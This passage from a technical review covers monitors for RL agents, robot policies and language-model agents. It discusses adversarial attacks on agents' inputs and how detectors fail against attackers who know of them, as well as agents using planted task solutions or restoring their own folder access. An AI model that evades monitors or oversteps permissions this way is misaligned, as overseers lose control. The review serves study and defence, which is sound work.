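The perfect scores in Pong are also less certain than they look, because a detector that catches 75% of attacked episodes has a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. The researchers also searched for the settings that gave the best results for each game and agent, which an operator who has never seen the attack can't do.

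AD3's misses in Freeway were less serious than they appear from the numbers. They occurred when the attack changed few of the agent's actions (only 20% to 30% in some episodes), and at least one of the attacks that AD3 often missed left the agent with a high score.

### Harmless changes and brief attacks

AD3's tests contained only normal and attacked episodes, so they can't show whether it distinguishes an attack from any other change in behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot starts serving a floor with many corners and turns after 40% of its forward moves. The divergence is 0.31, the same as in the earlier example, even if every parcel arrives on time. The operator could add trips on the new floor to the normal data, but an attack that makes the robot turn too often on the old floor would then be harder to detect.

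Brief attacks cause the opposite problem, because they may barely change the divergence. Suppose the robot has made 600 forward moves and turned after 60 of them, as usual. An attack then makes it turn after each of the next ten, which could be enough to send it down the stairs. The share of forward moves followed by a turn rises from 10% to 11.5%, and the divergence is only 0.001. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AD3 for attacks that last a whole episode.

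*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness in a detector that looks for hostile robots in a team by averaging how probable each robot's actions are. The detector flagged one aggressive robot at the start of a task, but stopped flagging it when the robot's later, normal actions raised the average. Some of the misses were harmless, since the detection rate for this type of robot rose from 88% to 96% when the calculation left out robots that had failed in their hostile aim.

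An alarm can correctly detect an attack but come too late to be useful. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated robot arm, trained by imitation, by adding a patterned patch to its camera images. When they removed the patch two seconds after it began to affect the robot's actions, the robot completed only 36% of its long tasks. When they instead added errors of the same size in random directions, it completed 90%. The attack had therefore led the robot into situations unusually hard to recover from, and a monitor with a 40-second warm-up would have been far too late.

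### Comparing actions on a predicted frame

A monitor can react much faster if it can predict what the agent should see. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next frame of a game from the previous frames and actions. Their detector runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the actual one, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

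Suppose the delivery robot's policy assigns its four actions probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 for the predicted frame, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for the received frame. The absolute differences add up to 0.12, which could easily come from a slightly blurred prediction. If an attack changes the probabilities for the received frame to 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01, the total rises to 1.88, close to the maximum of 2. The policy is equally confident with and without the attack, so checking its entropy would miss the attack, while comparing the two sets of probabilities would detect it.

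This comparison has several advantages over AD3. It checks every step separately, so it can catch a brief attack. A new route that requires more turns doesn't trigger a false alarm, as long as the predictor can still forecast what the robot will see. When the comparison detects an attack, the agent can act on the predicted frame instead of the received one.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on deep Q-networks in five Atari games, attacking each step with a probability of one half and counting only attacks that changed the agent's action. The detector generally did better than three methods that examine one frame at a time. One of these used dropout to estimate the policy's uncertainty, so here comparing actions worked better than estimating uncertainty explicitly, although dropout gives a fairly weak estimate.

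This method requires a separate model of the environment, trained on a million frames per game, so it no longer relies on the agent's behaviour alone. Like general detectors of changed dynamics, it would probably also react if the ball in Pong started moving faster. Detection in Pong improved as the frame predictor became more accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better in games and controlled indoor settings than in open environments, where appearances vary too much to predict.

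Tekgul and colleagues later rebuilt this defence and found that it worked well against some attacks but not others. In Pong, with pixel changes of at most 1%, it restored the agent's full 21-point win against an attack that calculates new changes for every input. The agent still lost by 21 against an attack that adds the same precomputed changes throughout the game, possibly because the predictor copies this constant pattern from earlier frames into its prediction, so the policy makes the same mistake on the predicted frame as on the actual one. The scores don't show whether the agent lost because the detector missed the attack or because the predicted frames led to bad actions.

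*ActFovea* (2026) applies a related idea to robots, using their movements and recent actions to work out how the camera image should change. A frozen picture is inconsistent with a moving arm, even though a policy might respond to that picture with ordinary actions.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about their defence. Later work has found that similar detectors do not reliably withstand an attacker who knows about them. How badly they fail depends on how much damage the attacker can still do while avoiding detection.

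Avoiding detection can make an attack on a team of agents less effective. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) trains each agent to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. An action's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its predicted probability to that of the most likely action. If an agent expects a teammate to go forward with probability 0.9 and turn with probability 0.1, a turn scores −2.2, but it scores 0 if the agent considers both equally likely. Unlike AD3, this detector takes the current situation into account, so it can learn that turning is normal at a corner.

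The researchers then trained attackers to reduce the team's reward while keeping the compromised agent's score normal. In most tasks, attackers that were harder to detect also did less damage. The exception was a task in which agents collect food together, where the detector caught an attacker only about 20% of the time even though it did as much damage as one that made no attempt to hide. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may see too little of what their teammates see, or that the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

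A later version handles continuous actions, such as motor forces. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), its AUROCs against attackers trained to evade it ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 across four simulated tasks. The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In one task, the team's average reward was 37.6 without an attack and 26.7 under the most harmful one. An attacker that made one agent act at random lowered the reward to 30.4, a drop about two-thirds as large, but the detector's AUROC was only 0.68.

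A more recent test on robots, *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026), had a much worse result. It studied a policy that writes a short plan in words before it acts. The monitor checks whether the action fits the written plan, whereas other monitors compare a robot's successive plans with each other. The monitor detected simple corruption almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996, but against an attacker that took it into account, the AUROC fell to 0.493, which is no better than chance. Under a strong attack on the camera images, no combination of the monitor with a detector of unusual actions raised the robot's success rate above what it achieved with no defence.

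Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact condition for a detector that uses learned values. Their attacker replaces the agent's sensor readings with simulated ones while steering the real machine towards disaster. The detector averages the Bellman error for each state-action pair and raises an alarm if any average is too large.

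Suppose the agent's Q-values are wrong by at most 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. Even without an attack, the average error can reach (1 + 0.9) × 1 = 1.9 points, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. An attacker's imperfect simulation also shifts the average, but the agent's own errors can cancel up to 1.9 points of that shift. The shift must therefore exceed 3.8 points for every combination of state and action to guarantee detection without false alarms, even over an unlimited period. A more accurate simulation causes a smaller shift, so detection is guaranteed only if the agent's Q-values are accurate enough relative to the attacker's simulation.

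## Inconsistent plans in robot policies

A monitor that counts how often each action follows another needs many steps, because a single action contains little information. Many recent robot policies provide more information because they output a short plan at every decision. The monitor can compare each plan with the previous one, and if the plans keep changing, the robot may be about to fail.

Most of these are generative policies, which work much like image generators. The network starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into an action chunk. Because the starting numbers are random, the same camera image can lead to different chunks. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that also take a written instruction, such as "put the pear in the dish". One of them, OpenVLA, produces actions the way a language model produces words and outputs only one action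 per decision.

A robot normally executes only the first part of a chunk before computing a new one. Suppose the delivery robot plans eight actions, executes four and plans again. The last four actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first four of the new one, so the monitor has two plans for those moments.

Most generative policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and engineers then tune some of them with reinforcement learning. Results for imitation-trained policies only partly apply to reinforcement-learning agents. An imitation-trained policy reproduces the variety in its demonstrations, so its action chunks differ where people acted differently. Training on reward tends to concentrate probability on a single action, which could remove much of this variety and change how much disagreement is normal. Römer and colleagues leave generative policies trained by reinforcement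 learning to future work.

### Measuring how much the plan shifts

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposed a monitor called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency). At every decision, STAC samples a batch of action chunks and measures how far the distribution of planned actions has moved since the previous decision, over the period that both batches cover. It uses batches because two single chunks can differ just from random sampling. The hypothesis is that large shifts tend to come before a failure.

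The monitor adds up these shifts over the run:

S(t) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(t)

Here D(i) is the statistical distance between the old and new distributions at the i-th replanning. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a fixed threshold, set by conformal calibration on the totals from successful runs.

A running total also grows with time, even if the plans stay just as consistent. Suppose each replanning adds 0.1 and a successful delivery takes 20 replannings, for a total of 2. With a threshold of 3, a failed delivery that adds the same 0.1 each time sets off the alarm at the 31st replanning, only because it has gone on so long. Römer and colleagues found that running totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. They conclude that the totals detect failures mainly by their length, which makes the alarms late.

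A harmless choice can also look like a shift. When the robot approaches a pillar, half of its sampled chunks may pass on the left and half on the right. Once it starts to move left, all of them pass on the left. This is a large change in the distribution, and STAC typically gives high scores at such moments, according to Römer and colleagues.

STAC averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.68 across five tasks, ranging from 0.48 for sorting blocks into boxes to 0.88 for pushing a chair into place. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs a monitor flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

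Later tests were less favourable. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured balanced accuracies between 0.51 and 0.72 in three simulated settings and three tasks on a real robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found an AUROC of 0.48 on simulated tasks, slightly worse than chance. One possible reason is that a stuck robot may keep producing the same plan, which counts as perfect consistency.

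### Failures with a consistent plan

A delivery robot that drives smoothly to the wrong desk has consistent plans, so STAC can't detect its mistake. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin made a similar mistake.

Agia and colleagues therefore pair STAC, which detects erratic behaviour, with a separate check that runs alongside it. This check uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to assess whether the robot is making progress on its task. It requires a large extra model and information about the task, so it relies on much more than the robot's behaviour.

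Such checks can also be slow. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this type from a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, while their own detector, which uses the policy's hidden states, took a millisecond and reached 0.84. Römer and colleagues add that vision-language models detect errors only once the errors are visible, so these models give no advance warning.

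### Requiring novelty and scattered plans together

Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its sampled chunks are also scattered.

FIPER measures novelty with random network distillation. One network, with fixed random weights, converts the policy's encoding of each observation into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs. Its errors are larger on unfamiliar scenes because it was not trained on them, so FIPER uses the size of the error as the novelty score.

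FIPER measures scatter using the entropy of a batch of chunks. The pillar is less of a problem for FIPER than for STAC, because two tight clusters of chunks still have low entropy. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent decisions, which makes it less sensitive to isolated spikes.

Neither a high novelty score nor high entropy should set off the alarm alone. New wallpaper, for example, would raise the novelty score but not necessarily the entropy, while a stretch of corridor where the human drivers were inconsistent would raise only the entropy.

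The researchers calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for STAC. It flagged 91% of the failures. Its alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum run time, and STAC's came after 42%.

FIPER also flagged 35% of the successful runs. If a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 deliveries, these rates produce 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones.

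These results rely on a threshold that the researchers set separately for each moment of a run, and the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover it. Even if a false alarm is unlikely at any one moment, the chance of at least one during the run can be much larger. With a threshold band that the guarantee does cover, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs and 72% of failures. Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.78, but the alarms came after 47% of the maximum time, which is later than STAC's, so FIPER was faster than STAC only without the guarantee.

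The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. The researchers trained the novelty detector and set the thresholds on the same runs, though they acknowledge that the proof doesn't allow this. Even without this problem, the standard conformal rule can't limit false alarms to less than about 9% with only 10 runs.

The window length and type of threshold were chosen for every method by which gave the best results on the test tasks. The comparison is therefore fair, but all the scores are probably higher than an operator would see on a new task.

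The scatter of the chunks contributed more than the novelty of the observations. Scatter alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for novelty alone. In tests by Liu and colleagues, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than a similar novelty detector in three of four simulated settings, by up to 9 percentage points. But when Liu and colleagues also took the timing of the alarms into account, the novelty detector did better than FIPER in three of the four.

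### Two numbers from each plan

Sampling many chunks takes time. Liu and colleagues measured 67 milliseconds for one decision by the VLA π0.5 and about 224 milliseconds when STAC or FIPER monitored it. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by computing two numbers from only the chunk that the policy outputs anyway.

One is the temporal consistency error, the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap:

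TCE(t) = 1 / ((H − s) · d) · Σ ‖a(t + i | t − s) − a(t + i | t)‖²

H is the number of actions in a chunk, s is how many of them the robot executes before replanning, and d is the number of values in one action. a(t + i | t) is the action for time t + i in the chunk computed at time t. The sum runs over the H − s overlapping actions, from i = 0 to H − s − 1.

Suppose the delivery robot's only action is its turning speed, positive for left and negative for right. Each chunk contains four actions, and the robot replans after two. The two remaining actions of the old chunk are 0.2 and 0.4. If the new chunk starts with 0.1 and 0.5, the error is (0.1² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.01, because the robot has only slightly corrected its plan. If the new chunk starts with −0.5 and −0.3, the error is (0.7² + 0.7²) / 2 = 0.49, because the robot now plans to turn right instead of left.

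The other number is the chunk's magnitude, the square root of the sum of all its squared actions:

ACM(t) = √( Σ ‖a(t + i | t)‖² )

This sum covers the whole chunk. If the first new chunk continues with 0.5 and 0.3, its magnitude is √0.60 = 0.77. If the second continues with −0.9 and −1.2, its magnitude is √2.59 = 1.61. Huang and colleagues argue that normal progress consists of small, smooth movements and that oversized corrections often come before a failure.

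A recurrent network with only about 24,000 parameters turns these numbers into a probability of failure. Before the run starts, it receives an encoding of the written instruction. At each decision, it receives the two numbers and the share of the time limit that has passed, and combines them with a summary of earlier steps. Huang and colleagues trained it on up to 50 runs per task and labelled every step of a failed run as a failure. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability so far exceeds a threshold set by conformal calibration.

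ActProbe learns from labelled successes and failures, so unlike STAC and FIPER, it needs examples of failures. Its main competitor, SAFE, learns from the same kind of labels but takes the policy's hidden states as input. One version of SAFE uses an MLP to score each step separately, and the other uses an LSTM, a recurrent network.

Huang and colleagues measured how well each detector separated failed from successful runs using only the first quarter of each run. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, so 50 is chance. LIBERO and RoboCasa are collections of simulated household and tabletop tasks. "STAC, one sample" compares single chunks instead of sampled batches, and doesn't apply to OpenVLA.

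| Policy and tasks | ActProbe | SAFE (MLP) | SAFE (LSTM) | STAC, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO, seen | 80.1 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| π0, LIBERO, unseen | 71.4 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO, seen | 76.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | – |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO, unseen | 73.8 | 67.9 | 55.9 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa, seen | 77.4 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 73.6 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa, unseen | 76.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 73.8 |
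| π0.5, RoboCasa short tasks, seen | 70.0 | 73.7 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa short tasks, unseen | 73.8 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa long tasks, seen | 82.7 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 77.7 |

ActProbe's advantage is largest on tasks the detectors weren't trained on, where it beats the MLP version of SAFE by 9 points on average. SAFE uses the policy's hidden states, which mix the appearance of the scene with what the policy is doing, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it learns details of the training tasks that don't carry over to new ones. Even the single-sample version of STAC, which uses no failure labels, beats SAFE on unseen tasks with π0 and GR00T.

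Results on seen tasks are mixed. ActProbe scores lower than SAFE with OpenVLA and on the short RoboCasa tasks with π0.5. In the first row, a variant of SAFE with a different training target scored 79.6, so ActProbe's lead there is only half a point. OpenVLA's plans contain a single action and never overlap, so the consistency error becomes the squared difference between consecutive actions, which measures jerky movement rather than a changing plan.

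Part of ActProbe's success comes from the written instruction. In a test on five categories of tasks with GR00T, it averaged 76.8 with the correct instruction and 67.3 without any, while SAFE averaged 65.7. The actions and elapsed time alone were thus about as informative as the hidden states, despite being so few numbers. The instruction may help because some instructions describe harder tasks.

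The time input could also inflate the results. Suppose a successful run takes 40 decisions and a failed one continues to the limit of 80. If the first quarter is relative to each run's own length, the detector receives 10 decisions from the successful run and 20 from the failed one. The highest of 20 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 10, which helps every detector. But ActProbe also receives the time directly, as an input that reaches 0.11 in the successful run and 0.24 in the failed one. In real use, nobody knows in advance when a quarter of the run is over. Huang and colleagues didn't test a detector that receives only the time, so it is unclear how much the time input affects the results.

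A result on a real robot is much weaker than the simulated ones. The researchers put GR00T on a humanoid robot and replayed 12 recorded attempts at each of two picking tasks, using detectors and thresholds that came entirely from simulation. ActProbe classified 6 and 5 of the 12 attempts correctly, SAFE 2 and 3, and single-sample STAC 0 and 1. Even ActProbe's total of 11 out of 24 is poor. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever did better, would get at least 12 right, because every attempt is either a failure or a success.

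Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe while tuning GR00T with reinforcement learning (PPO) on one simulated task, ending attempts that the detector predicted would fail. The policy reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulator steps, though some of that saving may have come from restarting immediately after a success, which the standard schedule didn't do. Because the policy's behaviour changed as it learned, they retrained the detector from scratch at every PPO step and kept adjusting its threshold. An operator who tunes a robot by reinforcement learning would probably have to recalibrate its monitor too.

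### Action signals against hidden states

Other comparisons from 2026 favour hidden states, but none of them included ActProbe. Park and colleagues improved on SAFE by changing how a detector learns from failed runs. A robot that drops a carrot just above the bowl may have done everything right until then, so labelling every step as a failure is misleading. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns to give the worst step of a failed run a higher score than the worst step of a successful run. Within a failed run, it also learns to give steps after the sharpest rise in score a higher average score than steps before it.

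On unseen simulated tasks with three VLAs, Hide-and-Seek had balanced accuracies of 0.83, 0.89 and 0.71, compared with 0.62, 0.49 and 0.59 for STAC and 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59 for FIPER's entropy score. Unlike the two action-based scores, Hide-and-Seek also learned from failed runs, so its use of hidden states doesn't fully explain the difference.

Park and colleagues also tested the entropy of OpenVLA's action probabilities and found a balanced accuracy between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as chance. This measure is the closest match among robots to the entropy alarm in CoinRun.

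Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that a hidden-state detector doesn't need examples of failures. They trained a linear model, called a progress probe, to predict from π0.5's hidden states what share of the task remains. The training data were successful demonstrations, in which the remaining share falls steadily from 1 to 0. The monitor compares this prediction with the share that would normally remain:

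score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe predicts that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, meaning the robot is behind schedule. The Bellman error that Du and colleagues used also compares progress with elapsed time, but it relies on a separately trained critic.

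Bhardwaj and colleagues compared detectors that take different inputs, using the same runs for each. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling moments after a failure from normal ones. The researchers left the new tasks out of the detectors' training.

| Detector | Input | Simulation, all tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | sampled chunks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
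| Entropy score from FIPER | sampled chunks | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Novelty score from FIPER | camera images | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SAFE (MLP) | hidden states | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Progress probe | hidden states | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In simulation, the entropy of the sampled chunks worked as well as the progress probe and held up equally well on new tasks. The novelty score fell almost to chance on new tasks, which makes sense because every moment of a new task is unfamiliar, whether the robot succeeds or not. How much the planned actions vary is more closely related to whether the policy can handle the situation.

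On the real robot, the entropy score dropped to 0.59 and the progress probe did clearly better than all the others. But each task had only 20 runs, and the results for individual tasks were erratic. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.84 when trained without that task and 0.26 when trained with it.

The progress probe also did well at telling whole failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 in simulation. Some of this may again reflect run length, because any run that goes on long enough will look like a failure. For example, at step 300 of a run that normally takes 200 steps, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so the score is 0.6 even if the probe predicts that only 10% remains.

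The progress probe's alarms also come late. With a threshold that flags 5% of successful runs, it had detected none of the failures by the end of the first quarter of the run, 19% by the halfway point and 64% by the end. The recurrent version of SAFE detected 11%, 37% and 72%. ActProbe's lead over SAFE comes from the first quarter, so it doesn't contradict the progress probe's good results. Actions may show signs of trouble earlier, while hidden states give clearer signs later, but none of these studies tested ActProbe and a progress probe on the same robot.

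The ranking also depends on the policy and the task. FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than the MLP version of SAFE in three of the four simulated settings tested by Liu and colleagues. On their real robot, SAFE scored higher on the cloth-folding task (0.69 against 0.51) and the plate-stacking task (0.89 against 0.76), while FIPER scored higher on the cube-picking task (0.80 against 0.68).

### A direct estimate of the policy's uncertainty

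None of these signals measures epistemic uncertainty. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for already-trained generative policies. Its method, CoMP, estimates how much the action chunk would change if the policy had slightly different weights that fit the training data about equally well.

CoMP models only the weights in the network's last layer, using a bell curve around their trained values. The curve is wide where the training data leave a weight poorly determined. It is difficult to work out how this range of weights affects the final chunk, because the policy uses the same weights at every step as it turns random numbers into actions.

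BayesDiff, an earlier method, treats the policy as if it drew new weights at each step, so errors in the weights largely cancel out. Suppose an error in the weights shifts the result at a rate with a variance of 1, and the policy takes 10 steps of length 0.1. If the error is the same at every step, the shifts add up and the final variance is (10 × 0.1)² = 1. If the errors are independent, the variance is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and with 100 steps of length 0.01 it falls to 0.01. Computing the actions in more, smaller steps would therefore make the policy look more certain, even without further training.

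CoMP tracks how the partly finished chunk depends on the weights, so the errors add up correctly. On three simulated tasks from the robomimic collection, the researchers compared both methods' variance estimates with the variance from 6,000 random draws of the weights. BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of that variance, while CoMP came within 0.2% of it.

They then used these estimates to detect failures. As FIPER does, they added up scores over a short window and tested thresholds, and they calibrated each detector on 20 successful runs per task. On nine LIBERO-90 tasks that π0.5 completed 30% to 70% of the time, the better of two versions of CoMP had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the best competing method that also works with a single trained policy.

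On robomimic, where the researchers moved the objects or the robot's arm at the start, CoMP only matched the best such method, with both at about 0.77. Two measures of disagreement between separately trained policies did better, at about 0.83, so training just one additional policy was more useful than a much more accurate calculation with the original one.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues compared CoMP only with other ways of estimating uncertainty, not with behavioural signals such as STAC, FIPER's entropy score or ActProbe. CoMP's 0.79 is close to the 0.78 that Römer and colleagues reported for FIPER, but the policies and tasks were different, so we can't tell from these numbers which is better. The experiment showed that explicit uncertainty can predict failures, but didn't test whether it predicts them better than behaviour does.

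Another of their experiments suggests why signals from a policy's output can miss important differences. They gave π0.5 the same ten scenes with increasingly vague instructions, such as "put the fruit in the bowl" instead of "pick up the banana and place it in the bowl". The uncertainty estimates hardly changed when they used only the information that normally reaches the last layer. When they also used the policy's encoding of the images and the instruction, the estimates from CoMP and most of the competing methods rose as the instructions became vaguer. The policy had encoded the difference, but little of it remained by the last layer. The novices in the games that Danesh and colleagues tested seemed to lose information in a similar way.

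CoMP is also slow. With π0.5 it took 1.85 seconds per decision, and even the fastest of the methods it was compared with took half a second. ActProbe adds about 3 milliseconds, so its signal, though less direct, may be the only one fast enough for a robot that must react while an object is slipping from its gripper.

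## What language-model agents notice and what their behaviour shows

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. The model reads a task, writes some reasoning and issues an action, such as a terminal command or a mouse click. Another program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Developers commonly train these models to imitate good examples, then tune them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks.

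A language-model agent's action distribution is harder to interpret than a game-playing agent's, because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) and many different strings of tokens amount to the same action. But the agent usually writes out its reasoning, which a CoinRun agent doesn't do, so researchers can look for direct signs that it noticed something unexpected, as well as signs that it is in trouble.

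### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the agents' working environments. In two sets of tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was an extra command whose help text said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". A run counted as a discovery if the file or command appeared in output the agent read, and as a use if the agent then issued any command that referred to it.

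The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning.

| Tasks | Runs with a discovery | Runs with a use |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied terminal work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, notes, payments) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The name of the file made little difference. When the researchers called it SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md, gpt-oss-120b used it in 7% of its SWE-Bench runs.

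Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, even under the best settings. On Terminal-Bench, this is true only of gpt-oss-120b, which used 46% of the solutions it discovered. Based on the rates in the table, the other two models used about 63% of theirs.

When an agent doesn't use a planted solution, that is also not always a failure. GLM-4.7 solved about 63% of the AppWorld tasks whether or not the solution was there, so it often didn't need it.

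### Ignoring is not the same as failing to notice

An agent might not use a solution it comes across because it didn't notice it, saw no use for it, or suspected a trap. To distinguish between these explanations, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself produced after each unused discovery. GLM-4.7 classified none of the cases as suspicion. In 78% to nearly 100% of these runs on AppWorld and SWE-Bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution.

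On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in half of the runs where it didn't use it. In most of these, it made no plan to look at the file, and in a few it wrote that it preferred its own approach. An agent can mention a solution without acting on it, as in one AppWorld run where the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, between a notes app and a bill-splitting app, and then looked up phone contacts.

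An agent may have processed information that its written reasoning doesn't mention, because that reasoning is an incomplete record of what a network computes. The agent's response to a reminder is better evidence. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the file on Terminal-Bench, the researchers inserted a message to ask whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The share of runs in which it used the solution rose from 37% to 53%. When they told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs. It could clearly use the solution, but often did not consider it without a prompt.

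More reasoning had a similar effect. The model gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 11% of runs on a low reasoning setting and 37% on a high one. On SWE-Bench, agents given an additional file-editing tool completed more tasks but used fewer of the solutions they discovered. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a familiar tool use it straight away instead of looking around first.

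Narrow training may also make agents less attentive. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on successful attempts at either a broad range of terminal tasks or AppWorld tasks alone. On AppWorld, the model trained only on AppWorld solved more tasks than the broadly trained one (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). They suggest that because tool outputs in expert examples always fit the expert's plan, the model learns to look for outputs that fit its own plan and gets no practice with ones that don't. They think reinforcement learning strengthens this habit, but they tested only imitation learning.

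### When a familiar strategy stops working

An agent can succeed without using a planted solution. A change that breaks its usual strategy is a stronger test, because the agent has to respond to it to succeed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built such changes automatically with a system called AGNI.

AGNI first has a strong model, GPT-5.5, solve a terminal task several times. It then lists the conditions the successful attempts relied on, such as a folder that accepts new files, and changes the environment so that one of these conditions no longer holds. The instructions and the test for success stay the same. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once without being told about the change.

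Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, five times each. The average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. The models encountered the altered part of the environment in 91% to 99% of runs, so the changes also affected strategies other than GPT-5.5's.

These drops don't measure how much ordinary software updates would harm an agent, because AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working. It also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, so the remaining set is easier than it might have been.

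Performance on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model adapted when the tasks changed. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the changes (94.5% against 92.7%) but much lower after them (61.9% against 74.7%).

To find out where the weaker models went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs from the first set and record whether the agent recognised the change, diagnosed its cause and revised its strategy.

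| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 frequently failed to work out what had changed. It failed the task in about 64 of every 100 runs but missed the change in only 20, so missing the change can explain at most a third of its failures. Some of its other failures were unrelated to the change, since it also failed 28% of the original tasks. The judge was also GPT-5.5, so it may somewhat favour that model's runs.

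Telling the agents about the change in advance, without saying how to deal with it, recovered 72% of the lost success on average. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out during the task what has changed. The remaining loss suggests that some altered tasks are harder even when the agent knows about the change.

Completing the task is also not always the right response to a change. An agent that finds a folder has become read-only succeeds on AGNI if it restores its own write access and carries on. In a real office, somebody may have locked the folder on purpose, so the agent should ask first.

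### Training on broken assumptions

Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to help the model adapt to altered tasks. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 unaltered tasks with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones.

Replacing half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half raised success on new altered tasks to 29.5%, with no loss on the original tasks. Varying the training levels also helped in CoinRun, but here the model didn't need to train on the particular change it would meet later. AGNI generated both the training and test changes, so the model may have partly learned what AGNI tends to alter. On a harder set of tasks, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

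Success on altered tasks rose further, to 37.9%, when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels can teach a model to write "diagnose" more often without improving its diagnoses. These rewards added at most one percentage point, and one version lowered success to 25.1%.

### Reading trouble from a computer-use agent

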